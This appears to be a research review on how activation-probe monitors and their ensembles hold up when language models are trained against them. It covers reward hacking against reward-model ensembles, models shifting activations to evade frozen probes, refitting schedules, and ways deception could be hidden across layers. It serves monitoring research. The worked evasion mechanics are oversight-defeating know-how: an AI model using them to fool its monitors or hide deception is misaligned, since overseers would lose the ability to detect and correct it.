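More recent work trains a new attacker against each defence. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) tests a defence that trains a model to keep its activations consistent when someone disguises a harmful request. Against the undefended GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a fixed set of attacks succeeded 12% of the time and an attacker trained against it succeeded 94% of the time. With the defence, these rates fell to 4.5% and 1%. When the smaller Qwen3-1.7B had the defence, the fixed attacks succeeded 2.4% of the time, but the trained attacker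 still succeeded 14% of the time. Some defences can therefore withstand attackers trained against them, though this one changes the model and adds no monitor.

### When silencing every member is worthwhile

Training may still favour evasion even if an ensemble makes it harder. The outcome depends on the penalty that low scores would remove, the loss added by evasion, and the loss added by actually changing the behaviour. In the two-coordinate example, silencing one probe along (1, 1)/√2 adds a loss of 15.8, while silencing one probe per coordinate adds 404. The table uses made-up values for the other two quantities and assumes that training finds the option with the lowest total loss.

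| Penalty removed | Cost of changing the behaviour | Result with one probe | Result with two probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | Evasion | Behaviour changes |
| 200 | 300 | Evasion | No change, and the probes keep firing |
| 500 | 450 | Evasion | Evasion |

The ensemble can change the behaviour only if evasion adds more to the loss than changing the behaviour does. Increasing the penalty's weight in the objective doesn't help with this. In the second row, a penalty of 500 would make the behaviour change, because the change adds 300 to the loss and evasion adds 404. In the third row, no penalty is large enough, because evasion always adds less than the change does.

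The third premise therefore needs a stronger form than usual, and that form makes the kind of behaviour matter. An ensemble may succeed against a habit the model can easily lose, such as a rude tone, but fail against one that earns a high reward elsewhere in training.

### Ensembles of reward models

Reward models provide evidence about ensembles when training changes the model's weights. A reward model scores a language model's answers so that training can favour the better ones. Developers usually build one by replacing a language model's output layer with a single weighted sum of its last-layer activations, so its final step is a linear probe. Unlike an activation monitor, a reward model processes the answer with its own layers and never receives the activations of the model under training. The counterpart of evading a monitor is reward hacking, in which the score rises but the answers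 don't improve.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times on the same preference data to make 25 reward models. The reward models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data. Their scores differed much more on answers from a language model trained to score highly on one of them, especially when the reward models came from different pretraining runs.

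They then compared ensembles of five reward models with single ones. In one test, the reward models chose among candidate summaries, and a larger reward model judged how often the choice beat a summary from the original language model. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately won 90% of the time, ensembles whose members shared pretraining won 87.3%, and single reward models won 85.3%. Separate pretraining accounted for more than half of the modest 4.7-point gain. Probes fitted on one language model all share its pretraining, so they resemble the weaker type of ensemble.

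*UMM-RM* (2025) describes an earlier comparison in which ensembles of linear heads on one shared network were less effective against reward hacking than ensembles whose members each had their own LoRA adapter. The linear heads are an even closer parallel to probes, since several probes can use the same layer.

None of the ensembles prevented reward hacking completely. In one preference dataset, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After training against an ensemble whose members had different pretraining, about half of the model's answers were lists. In another task, summaries doubled in length, and in a third, training for factual accuracy produced short summaries with few numbers. Every member of the ensemble gave higher scores for these changes, so combining the scores could not discourage them.

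Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong way. Linear probes are particularly prone to this because their scores keep falling however far an activation moves against the weights. Eisenstein and colleagues contrast their results with those of Coste and colleagues, who concluded in 2023 that ensembles effectively mitigate the problem. Coste and colleagues used synthetic preference labels instead of the human labels used by Eisenstein and colleagues.

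Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate each member's error into a part c that all J members share and a part u that is its own. If these are independent,

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

Adding members shrinks only the second term. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a related result for n unbiased reward models: the performance lost to reward hacking shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. But it notes that members tuned from one base model may share errors that never average out. In tests by Afrin and Shihab, four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. The expression they use to compute this number also appears under the square root in the formula for K probes, so four probes with the same overlap would require a shift only 22% longer than a single probe would.

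Disagreement among the members of an ensemble can't reveal an error they all share. If every judge overrates an answer by the same amount, their scores are identical to those of accurate judges scoring a better answer. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the scores alone can distinguish the two cases. A developer who uses disagreement between probes as a warning of evasion will miss any evasion that lowers all their scores by the same amount. Detecting it requires a check from outside the ensemble, such as a behavioural test.

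Afrin and Shihab also had judges pick the best of 32 answers to each mathematics problem. On a scale from 0 to 1, panels of five judges overestimated the chosen answer's quality by 0.107 less than single judges did, but the answers they chose were only 0.028 better. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores clearly beat a plain average. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so there was often no good answer to choose.

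### Fitting a monitor on shifted activations

Another way to strengthen a monitor is to fit it on examples that someone has altered to defeat it. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this method, adversarial training, as a min-max problem. For a linear monitor on activations, the problem is

minimise over w and b: the average over examples of max over δ of loss(w · (h + δ) + b, label)

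The inner step finds the allowed shift δ that increases the loss most, and the outer step adjusts the monitor to perform well despite that shift. Finding the worst change to a text is hard because words are discrete. Activations are continuous, and for a linear monitor the worst shift of length ε lowers a harmful example's score by ε|w|. The fitted monitor still has one direction, but adversarial training can change that direction.

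Which probe adversarial training produces depends on how the developer measures the size of a shift. In the two-coordinate example, plain distance treats the idle coordinate and the needed one alike, so training does not push the probe toward either. If the developer instead limits the penalty δᵀCδ, any limit above 16 rules out the probe along (1, 1)/√2, and a limit of 403 rules out almost everything except weights close to (1, 100). Adversarial training can therefore find the well-aimed single probe, but only if the developer has a good, up-to-date estimate of C.

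Refitting a monitor during training is a rough version of the same method, because the changing model supplies the shifted activations. The model can actually produce these shifts, which may not be true of arbitrary changes to an activation. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, training against continuously refitted probes made models more resistant to adversarial prompts without explicit adversarial training. That result is about the models' answers and doesn't show that the final probes were harder to evade.

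*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) comes close to fitting probes in this way. It applies worst-case shifts to activations inside text classifiers built from language models. Training only a small added component gave a better balance between robustness and compute than earlier methods. The component worked best when it was applied to the last part of the text and not to very late layers.

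*Latent Undertow* (2026) studies how ordinary typing errors affect probes, without deliberate evasion. Probes fitted on examples with typing errors still lost 3.7 percentage points. Adding a short suffix to the text and probing the activation there reduced the loss to 0.6 points, because a typo changes activations most at the altered token and the effect fades quickly after it. Probe placement can therefore matter more than adding altered examples to the training data. Gradient pressure can act at every token, so the suffix may not protect against it as well.

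Adversarial training protects mainly against the kinds of change used during training. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, and attributed this to weak attacks during training. A monitor fitted only on small shifts, or only on shifts against its current weights, may likewise fail against other changes.

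### Pairing a probe with a text classifier

The strongest evidence for combining monitors comes from ensembles whose members use different information. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic compared its all-layer linear probe with two text classifiers, one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and another about a third of the size. Anthropic tested these monitors on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, using thresholds that flagged 0.1% of ordinary conversations.

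The probe alone missed about 1.4% of successful attempts, almost matching the larger text classifier and beating the smaller one. Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier worked better than either alone, and better than averaging the two text classifiers. The larger classifier's scores also correlated less with the probe's than with the smaller classifier's. All three monitors learned from the same kind of data, so their errors probably differ because they use different inputs or process them differently.

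The probe was also a better classifier than the small text model it replaced, which favours it in this comparison. The lower correlation supports the explanation that variety helped, but a cleaner test would add a second text classifier as accurate as the probe.

The team also compared complete systems in tests where people looked for serious weaknesses:

| System | Serious weaknesses found | Queries | Rate per thousand queries | Computing cost relative to the previous generation |
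|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two text classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 27.8% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 3.5% |

The cost saving is clear, but the difference in robustness could easily be due to chance. If both systems had the same underlying rate of weaknesses, the second would still have had one or none about half the time.

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind combined a probe with a prompted language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used the probe alone when its score was clearly high or low, and sent the remaining prompts, about 8%, to Gemini. The combination had a lower error rate than either monitor alone, but the error bars were wide. The table shows the share of cyberattack requests that each monitor missed on its own, including a second probe whose design came from an automated search. These results suggest why combining monitors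 could help.

| Type of request | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Selected probe | Probe from automated search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and direct | 8.6% | 8.6% | 9.7% |
| Inside a very long prompt | 6.1% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Spread over several turns | 13.5% | 26.3% | 32.1% |
| Known jailbreaks | 8.7% | 2.4% | 11.3% |
| Rewritten as a story | 20.7% | 42.5% | 27.6% |

The two probes use the same model's activations but combine tokens differently, and they also have different weaknesses. These averages don't show whether two monitors miss the same requests, so a developer choosing monitors for an ensemble would need to compare their errors on each request.

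Both companies tested crafted inputs on models with fixed weights, not models trained against the monitors. In such training, how a system combines its monitors could matter a great deal. In both systems, a probe screens every exchange, and the text classifier runs only if the probe's score is high enough. Training that lowered the probe's score would therefore disable the classifier too, even if the text stayed the same. Averaging the scores has a similar weakness, because a very low score from the probe can cancel a high one from the classifier. Running both monitors on every exchange and flagging when either fires avoids these problems, but takes more compute and causes more false alarms.

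If an ensemble pairs a probe with a classifier that reads the model's output, a shift in activations that leaves the output unchanged can stop the probe from firing without affecting the classifier. The argument for ensembles requires this independence, which a second linear probe at the same layer is unlikely to provide. The classifier helps only when the text reveals the misbehaviour, as with instructions for a weapon. If a model deceives without leaving any sign in its output, the ensemble has to rely on its probes.

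## Training experiments that compare one probe with several

Two groups have trained language models against one probe and against several. These experiments directly test what happens when a training objective contains an activation monitor, whereas reward models and crafted prompts give only indirect evidence. In September 2026, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, from ETH Zurich and Tübingen, varied the number of probes, their shape and whether the researchers refitted them during training. In October 2025, Wehner and Fritz compared one toxicity probe with ten.

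### Four monitors and three schedules

To test whether probes can make a harmful model harmless, the ETH Zurich and Tübingen group started with Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which has no moderation mechanism, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct from which the group had removed the refusal direction. Both models comply with harmful requests. For honesty, the group trained Qwen3-14B, which reasons before it answers.

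The four monitors were a linear probe, a non-linear probe, a polytope of sixteen linear probes and a polytope of sixteen non-linear ones. For harmfulness, they learned from 750 harmful and 750 benign answers in BeaverTails, a public dataset of labelled answers. At each training step the model wrote replies to eight harmful and eight benign prompts, and the probes scored every token of those replies at layer 19. Training then adjusted the model to reduce

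total loss = probe loss + β × KL divergence from the original model

The probe loss sums max(0, 1 + z) over the probes and averages over tokens. The KL term covers a separate set of benign exchanges, with β set to 16 for Mistral and 4 for Llama. Because the probe penalties are summed, a token that scores 0 on every probe is penalised sixteen times as much with sixteen probes as with one. Going from one probe to sixteen can therefore also change the weight the objective gives to low scores relative to staying close to the original model.

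The group also replaced this penalty, a hinge loss, with cross-entropy, whose gradient never reaches zero. The trade-off between harmfulness and general ability was almost the same.

The probes followed one of three schedules. Frozen probes kept their original weights. Continuously updated probes resumed fitting from their current weights after every change to the model, for 2,000 steps with a single probe and 500 with a polytope. Retrained probes started from scratch each time. Both kinds of refitting used the original labelled answers, with new activations from the changed model.

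### Refitting mattered more than the number of probes

With every frozen monitor, the probe loss reached zero while the average StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 to 1, stayed above 0.40 on 100 harmful prompts. Refitting reduced harmfulness much further. From each run, the group took the version of the model that was least harmful on those prompts while keeping at least 95% of its original score on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. It then tested these models on 40 other harmful prompts:

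| Model | Monitor | Before training | Frozen | Continuously updated | Retrained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | One linear probe | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Mistral | Sixteen non-linear probes | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Llama | One linear probe | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Llama | Sixteen non-linear probes | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

The frozen columns are the most direct test so far of whether extra directions protect a fixed monitor. The extra directions gave no protection in this test, since both models stayed slightly more harmful after training against sixteen frozen probes than after training against one.

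Whether sixteen refitted probes did better than one depended on the refitting schedule. The sixteen probes did better on both models with continuous updating, but worse on Llama with retraining from scratch. In a separate experiment, the group also scored the same models on the same prompts. The sixteen probes again did better on both models with continuous updating, scoring 0.05 against 0.09 for Mistral and 0.13 against 0.35 for Llama. But the order reversed for the retrained Mistral models, with 0.16 for the sixteen probes and 0.12 for the single one. Differences of a few hundredths are therefore too small to interpret.

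The table's comparison also varies the type of probe along with the number, since the sixteen probes are non-linear and the single one is linear. In an appendix, the group isolated the effect of number by training Mistral against polytopes of 1, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 continuously updated non-linear probes. The six trade-off curves overlapped, with only a slight advantage for 64, and the single linear probe did about as well. One possible reason is that the probes overlap, which can remove most of the benefit of adding more. Refitting may also have made extra probes largely unnecessary by moving the single probe to wherever the classes still differed.

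### Several probes did best on honesty

The advantage of using several probes is clearer in the honesty results. The group fitted probes on examples of models instructed to deceive, trained Qwen3-14B for up to 30 steps with continuous updating, and measured honesty on 100 prompts from MASK.

| Monitor at each layer | Share of honest answers |
|---|---|
| No probe training | 0.47 |
| One linear probe | 0.63 |
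| Sixteen non-linear probes | 0.70 |
| Sixteen linear probes | 0.75 |

All three trained models kept at least 95% of their general ability. The best result came from a polytope with flat faces, so the non-linear features do not explain the improvement. The honesty objective adds up the losses from sixteen layers, so "one probe" here means one per layer, or sixteen in total, and each polytope condition has 256.

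The gap between 0.63 and 0.75 is twelve prompts out of 100. If the two sets of answers were independent, the standard error of the gap would be about 6.5 prompts, so chance could explain a good part of it. The group also used the same 100 prompts to pick the most honest version from each run, which tends to inflate all three trained scores. It avoided this problem in its harmfulness comparison by testing on new prompts.

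Whether the non-linear polytope raised honesty more than the single probe depended on the kind of question. On questions about statistics, honesty rose from 0.60 to 0.90 with the polytope and did not rise with the single probe. On requests for disinformation, it rose from 0.17 to 0.33 with the polytope and to 0.50 with the single probe. These categories contain few prompts, but the pattern is a reason to check how an ensemble affects each form of dishonesty, as well as its average effect.

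### What replaced the harmful answers

A model can get a low StrongREJECT score without refusing. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama model explained that a "bomb" can be a very tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, which compares the same three schedules, reports that trained models typically reinterpret the request as something benign or enthusiastically change the subject.

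The September study classified the replies in more detail and found a less favourable mix. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of replies from the selected models with continuously updated probes. Some replies looked like compliance but contained only placeholders or code that could not work. A large share, especially from Mistral, was disrupted text, such as one sentence repeated over and over or a list of numbers with nothing after them. Training can produce such replies because the objective penalises activations associated with harm but includes no examples of good replies to harmful requests.

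The damage was mostly confined to harmful prompts. The selected models fully or partly refused at most 6% of 250 safe requests that sounded dangerous. The honesty training did not disrupt the text either. When asked for an article proving that Tyrannosaurus rex never existed, the original Qwen model made up whistleblowers and a congressional hearing. A probe-trained version replied that the fossil evidence for the dinosaur was overwhelming.

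The new behaviour was also easy to remove. The group took four of the Llama models trained with refitted probes and fine-tuned them on 400 harmless conversations. All four became harmful again, with one going from 0.09 to 0.83, whereas the original Llama 3 8B Instruct stayed at 0.12. The group suggests, but did not test, that further training overrides the small set of added weights that made the models safe. If so, the probes changed the models' behaviour but left most of their ability to behave harmfully, and a developer would have to keep monitoring after any later fine-tuning.

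### One and ten toxicity probes

Wehner and Fritz tested ensembles of frozen linear probes on a much smaller model, Gemma-3-1B. They used the probes in two ways, only one of which puts gradient pressure on the activations that the probes score.

In the preference condition, the original model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. One probe, or the average probability from ten, picked the least and most toxic replies for each comment. Direct preference optimisation then made the model more likely to write the preferred reply and less likely to write the rejected one. The baseline used a text classifier to choose the pairs.

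| Source of the preferences | Toxic replies | AUROC of held-out probes | AUROC of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Training with ten probes, one probe, or the text classifier reduced toxicity from 23% in each case. Toxicity remained easiest to detect after training with ten probes and was hardest to detect after training with the text classifier. Wehner and Fritz suggest that the model has to preserve the features that distinguish preferred replies from rejected ones. This explanation is plausible, but the results are noisy and come from single runs.

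This condition doesn't show that ten probes resist gradient pressure. The probes labelled pairs of texts before training began, and the training loss contained only the probabilities of those texts, so its gradient never passed through a probe. A shift in activations that lowered a probe's score without changing those probabilities would have left the loss the same, so training put no pressure on the model to make such a shift.

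The fine-tuning condition does test gradient pressure. The model was trained to predict toxic comments, and the loss included a frozen probe's estimate of toxicity. The gradient of that estimate passes through the probe's weights to the activation, then to the weights of all the earlier layers. Training could therefore lower the loss by shifting the activations in the direction that lowers the probe's estimate.

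| Penalty in the loss | Toxic replies | AUROC of training probes | AUROC of held-out probes | AUROC of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| One probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Training with ten probes produced the same share of toxic replies as training with one, only three percentage points lower than fine-tuning without a penalty. The probes used in training lost some accuracy, but new probes were about as accurate as they were without the penalty. Wehner and Fritz think that training lowered the scores of both toxic and non-toxic text, so a lower threshold would restore much of the accuracy of the probes used in training.

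This condition is a weak test of an ensemble, though, because the ten probes never acted together. Wehner and Fritz used a different probe for each stretch of training, after a preliminary comparison in which this worked better than averaging the probes' probabilities. A model trained this way can lower one probe's score at a time. In the same comparison, averaging all ten still left 36% to 42% of replies toxic, even when the penalty's weight was a thousand times larger.

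The penalty was also poorly suited to changing what the model writes. It applied to activations on comments from the training data, whose wording the model could not alter, so writing politer replies would not have directly reduced it. The ETH Zurich and Tübingen group scored the model's own replies, so its objective more closely matched the behaviour it wanted to change.

Wehner and Fritz also summarise research in which rewarding models for low scores defeated standard linear probes.

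### Why a refitted probe can succeed where a frozen one fails

In the ETH Zurich and Tübingen group's plot of the frozen linear probe's scores, the averages for harmful and benign text fell together until both were below the threshold, but the two classes stayed apart. This matches the first section's example, in which every activation shifts in the same way. Later layers can learn to undo such a shift, so the model may be able to evade the probe this way with almost no loss of performance.

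A frozen polytope of linear probes has the same weakness whenever some direction lowers all its scores. If the probes' weight vectors all have positive cosines with each other, the negative of their average is such a direction. Shifting all activations far enough along it stops sixteen probes from firing on any text. The polytope's advantage in the worked example assumed that benign activations stay fixed, but training can move them. A monitor that measures distance from typical benign activations would not have this weakness, but none of these experiments used one.

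A common shift can't fully explain the result, however, because it would leave the old probe's AUROC unchanged. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, repeated the harmfulness experiment at the interpretability company Goodfire. The original probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, whether the probe used in training was frozen or refitted. The hinge loss could cause this drop because it pushes only tokens that score above −1. Harmful tokens would then move further than benign ones, and the two groups' scores would begin to overlap.

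The two-coordinate example shows that second kind of movement. Moving the needed coordinate carries 100 times the penalty of moving the idle one, so the lowest-penalty way to reduce the score of the probe along (1, 1)/√2 to zero moved the flagged activations from (2, 2) to about (−1.96, 1.96). They are still 2.77 away from the benign activations at (0, 0), compared with 2.83 before, so a new probe along (−1, 1)/√2 separates the classes almost as well as the old one did.

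What happens next depends on how often the developer refits. Suppose the developer waits until the model has completely evaded each probe. The cheapest way to silence the new probe is to move the idle coordinate back again:

| Probes evaded | Flagged activations | Distance from benign |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 2) | 2.83 |
| 1 | (−1.96, 1.96) | 2.77 |
| 2 | (1.92, 1.92) | 2.72 |
| 3 | (−1.88, 1.88) | 2.66 |

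The needed coordinate shrinks by only 2% each round, so halving it would take 35 rounds. After the second round the original probe would fire again, but the developer has discarded it. Keeping the old probe alongside the new one would end the cycle, because keeping both from firing requires moving both coordinates to zero. An ensemble can therefore be useful as a record of earlier evasions, even if its probes add little when the developer fits them all at the start.

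Refitting the probe after every small step gives a different result. Suppose each step lowers the score along the current mean difference in the way that least harms the model's performance. The idle coordinate then shrinks a hundred times as fast as the needed one, relative to its size. By the time it has fallen from 2 to 0.02, the needed coordinate is still at 1.91, and the refitted probe points almost entirely along it. From then on, the model can lower the score only by changing the coordinate it needs. In the earlier example, a developer had to know which coordinate the model needed in order to place a single probe well. Frequent refitting removes that requirement, which may be why one refitted probe did about as well as many in the harmfulness experiments.

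The refitted probes in the ETH Zurich and Tübingen experiments turned by up to about 90 degrees. A probe would rotate whether it was closing in on the needed components or being led back and forth, so the angles alone can't distinguish the two. The large drop in harmfulness makes the first explanation more likely in these experiments.

Fel and colleagues found a similar effect of timing in an image model that had learned to classify birds by their backgrounds. They penalised the classifier's dependence on a background direction, but when they kept that direction fixed, the model moved the background information to another direction. Recalculating the direction kept the penalty on the background information, though the dependence could grow back if the gaps between recalculations were long. When they recalculated it every 50 steps, accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background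 rose from about 85% to 95%. The right interval for a probe may be quite different, because their penalty was based on what the classifier used rather than on a monitor's score.

### What lasting success requires

If a developer keeps refitting a linear probe on correctly labelled examples of the model's current behaviour, the training pressure from the probe disappears permanently only when the two classes have equal mean activations. This is the condition for linear guardedness, and in the example it requires the flagged activations to average (0, 0).

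A linear probe can stop detecting the flagged activations because the model's behaviour changes. The coordinate that later layers used to produce the harmful reply falls to zero, and the model writes something else. The probe can also fail while the behaviour continues. If half of the flagged activations move to (0, 2) and half to (0, −2), their mean is (0, 0), and refitting a linear probe no longer helps. A later layer can still recover the distinction from the absolute value of the second coordinate, and so can a pair of probes with opposite weights.

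The ETH Zurich and Tübingen group refitted the probes on a fixed set of labelled answers but applied the penalty to the model's own replies. The model could therefore have satisfied the penalty with harmful replies whose activations differed from those of the labelled ones, though the behavioural tests suggest that this was not the main effect. Training could also make the model's own replies look benign to the probes without changing how the model represents harmful text written by someone else, so the harmful and benign labelled answers never had to reach equal mean activations.

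### The dispute over refitting

New linear probes fitted after training detected harmful answers about as well as probes fitted to the original models. The table gives the AUROC at the best layer.

| Monitor used in training | Schedule | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| One linear probe | Frozen | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| One linear probe | Continuously updated | 0.87 | 0.90 |
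| One linear probe | Retrained from scratch | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Sixteen non-linear probes | Frozen | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Sixteen non-linear probes | Continuously updated | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Sixteen non-linear probes | Retrained from scratch | 0.84 | 0.86 |

New probes for dishonesty had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 after training, compared with 0.99 before. The ETH Zurich and Tübingen group sees these results as evidence against a rule that developers should never train on interpretability signals.

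Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, also rejects a blanket rule but said in February 2026 that repeated refitting was a particular worry. If a model evades a frozen probe, a developer can probably fit another one afterwards. Refitting during training penalises each new form of the property that a probe can read, and Nanda expects that enough refitting will eventually leave no readable form. Nanda also thinks refitting probably makes the training more effective, so it could improve behaviour but damage later monitoring.

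The table shows little evidence of that trade-off. Training against sixteen probes lowered the AUROC of new probes by 0.02 to 0.04, but almost all of that drop also occurred when the sixteen were frozen, so refitting didn't cause it. Some later layers did become harder to read when the group retrained probes from scratch after every step, which is the only hint in Nanda's favour.

The honesty figures are less reassuring than they look because they come from new examples of the same instructed deception the group used to fit its probes. On MASK, where the group measured the change in behaviour, the monitor was already weak before training and became only slightly weaker. New probes had an AUROC of 0.73 in the original model and 0.69 to 0.72 after training.

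New probes may also detect something broader than harm. When the trained Llama model turned a bomb into a dessert in its reply, a newly fitted probe scored the word "bomb" highest, although the reply was harmless. A probe that responds partly to dangerous subjects can keep a high AUROC on labelled answers without precisely monitoring what the model is doing.

Fifty training steps also provide little evidence about the effects of longer training. Fel and colleagues continued the Mistral experiment for 400 updates. By then the original probe had an AUROC of 0.30, well below chance, but new linear probes still reached 0.83 to 0.87. A small non-linear network improved on them by only 0.02 to 0.04, about as much as in a model trained without a harm penalty. Harmfulness had therefore moved to other directions rather than into a non-linear form.

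This supports the ETH Zurich and Tübingen result, but Fel and colleagues used only one random seed. The activations also grew until many tokens passed a size limit, beyond which the training procedure ignored them. The probe no longer put training pressure on those tokens, so the long run of 400 updates tested refitting less severely than it would have if all tokens had counted.

In other experiments, training did make concepts hard to read with a linear probe. After a toy network was trained against a refitted probe, a new linear probe at the same layer had an AUROC of 0.62. Fel and colleagues applied the LEACE edit at one layer of their image model while training continued. New linear probes for the background then fell to 0.59 at that layer, but non-linear probes stayed above 0.98 because the two classes' activations still had different covariances. This result bears on the question that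 Belrose and colleagues left open, since the model kept the concept in non-linear form when trained under a constraint of equal means. However, the edit enforced that constraint directly, whereas the language models were trained to lower the scores by gradient descent, which did not equalise the means on labelled text.

The difference may depend on how much the training objective penalises the model for changing its behaviour. Nothing in the ETH Zurich and Tübingen objective rewarded harmful or dishonest replies, so giving up the behaviour added little to the loss and made a non-linear encoding unnecessary. Nanda's concern applies most strongly to a model that earns reward by deceiving. A fair test would reward the unwanted behaviour while repeatedly refitting the probes, then look for the behaviour with linear and non-linear monitors that were not used in training.

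## Monitors that read several layers

A model that earns reward by deceiving has to carry the relevant information from the layer that computes it to the layers that use it. Hiding that information at one layer may not hide it at the next, so probes at several layers might detect what probes at a single layer would miss, however many there were. But all layers share the residual stream, so a single early change can persist and lower the scores of probes at many later layers.

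### When a second layer helps

Suppose honest texts have the activation (0, 0) after layer 1 and deceptive texts have (2, 0). Layer 2 adds the absolute value of the first coordinate to the second, and the model deceives when the second coordinate is large. Training against a probe at layer 1 could then move half of the deceptive texts to (−2, 0):

| Text | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
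| Honest | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Deceptive, first half | (2, 0) | (2, 2) |
| Deceptive, second half | (−2, 0) | (−2, 2) |

Both classes now have the same mean after layer 1, so linear probes fitted separately there no longer help, however many there are. After layer 2, a single probe on the second coordinate scores 2 on every deceptive text. Training can't lower that score without lowering the number that makes the model deceive.

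Training might instead postpone the absolute-value step to a layer that the monitor doesn't read, but only up to a point, because the model's final step is linear apart from a rescaling, as Elhage and colleagues describe. If deception raises some token's average score, the class means of the rescaled activations entering this final step must differ. This guarantee is weak, because a model that falsely answers "yes" in one conversation and "no" in another may not raise any token's average score. A probe so close to the output may also detect little that a text classifier would miss.

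Erasure experiments show that later layers can recover a concept erased from an earlier one. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) used INLP to remove part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT, then fitted new probes at the later layers. Removing it from any of the first seven layers lowered the later probes' accuracy by only 6 to 13 percentage points, while removing it from a later layer lowered their accuracy by 17 to 46 points.

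The pattern reversed when the researchers masked the word that the probe had to classify. After removal at the second layer, probes on later layers reached only 33% to 42% accuracy. This is likely because later layers can work out the part of speech again from a visible word, but have less to work from when the word is masked. A model that lies about a document in its context still has the document, so it could probably recompute what the edit removed, though BERT is an imperfect comparison because nobody trained it to keep the information hidden.

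### When one shift silences both layers

Suppose a flagged text has the activation (2, 2) after layer 1, where the first coordinate is idle and the second is needed. Layer 2 reads only the second coordinate and adds half its value back to it, which gives (2, 3). Benign activations are (0, 0) at both layers, and each layer has a probe with weights (1, 1).

| First coordinate shifted by | After layer 1 | Score | After layer 2 | Score |
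|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 2) | 4 | (2, 3) | 5 |
| −4 | (−2, 2) | 0 | (−2, 3) | 1 |
| −5 | (−3, 2) | −1 | (−3, 3) | 0 |

A shift of 4 brings the layer 1 probe to the benign level, and a shift of 5 does the same for both probes. Neither shift changes the needed coordinate. Adding similar probes at twenty more layers would not help if none of them required a shift of more than 5.

This works because layer 2 doesn't change the first coordinate. Not every layer would preserve it, since Elhage and colleagues found hints that some neurons and attention heads delete what earlier layers wrote. If layer 2 reset the first coordinate to zero, the activation there would be (0, 3) whatever the shift, and the second probe would still fire. A probe that reads only the needed coordinate would also fire, but it would work equally well at layer 1.

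### How far directions change with depth

How much a persistent shift lowers later scores depends on whether probes at different layers use similar directions.

In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) measured the difference between class means at every layer for 17 concepts in 29 models, and divided each model's layers into regions, each containing one peak in how well the concept's classes separate. The directions at the start and end of a region had an average cosine of 0.285, whereas estimation noise alone would have left it at about 0.97. A revised version withdrew several earlier claims, but this rotation remains its main finding. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) also reports that steering directions change with depth. The exception was a direction for a risk-taking persona, which kept a cosine of about 0.4 to 0.5 across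 14 to 16 layers.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) found that probe directions were much more stable in the later part of a network. Probes for the model's preferences at layers 29 to 59 had cosines of at least 0.5 with each other, and at least 0.8 between neighbouring layers. A probe fitted at any layer from about 26 onwards predicted well at the others. The directions were nearly perpendicular only in the early layers.

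The formula for K probes gives a rough idea of what these cosines are worth, if a shift persists unchanged and every probe scores equally:

| Cosine between layers | Shift needed for two layers, relative to one | Ceiling for any number of layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.285 | 1.25 | 1.87 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.41 |
| 0.8 | 1.05 | 1.12 |

Neighbouring late layers may therefore add very little, and a developer would do better to space the probes widely.

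Comparing activations would be a misleading way to judge whether two layers represent a concept along the same direction. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that activations at neighbouring layers often have a cosine close to 1. But those activations can share a large component that has nothing to do with the concept. Suppose deceptive text has the activation (10, 1, 0) at one layer and (10, 0, 1) at the next, while honest text has (10, −1, 0) and (10, 0, −1). The two deceptive activations have a cosine of 0.99, but the mean differences between deceptive and honest text, (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2), are perpendicular.

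Monitors that use different directions can still fail together, because later activations depend on earlier ones. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) fitted linear probes throughout an image classifier and altered images to fool one probe at a time. Each change mostly affected probes in the same part of the network (early, middle or late), and probes elsewhere remained largely correct. This encouraged them to build a defence that combines predictions from several layers.

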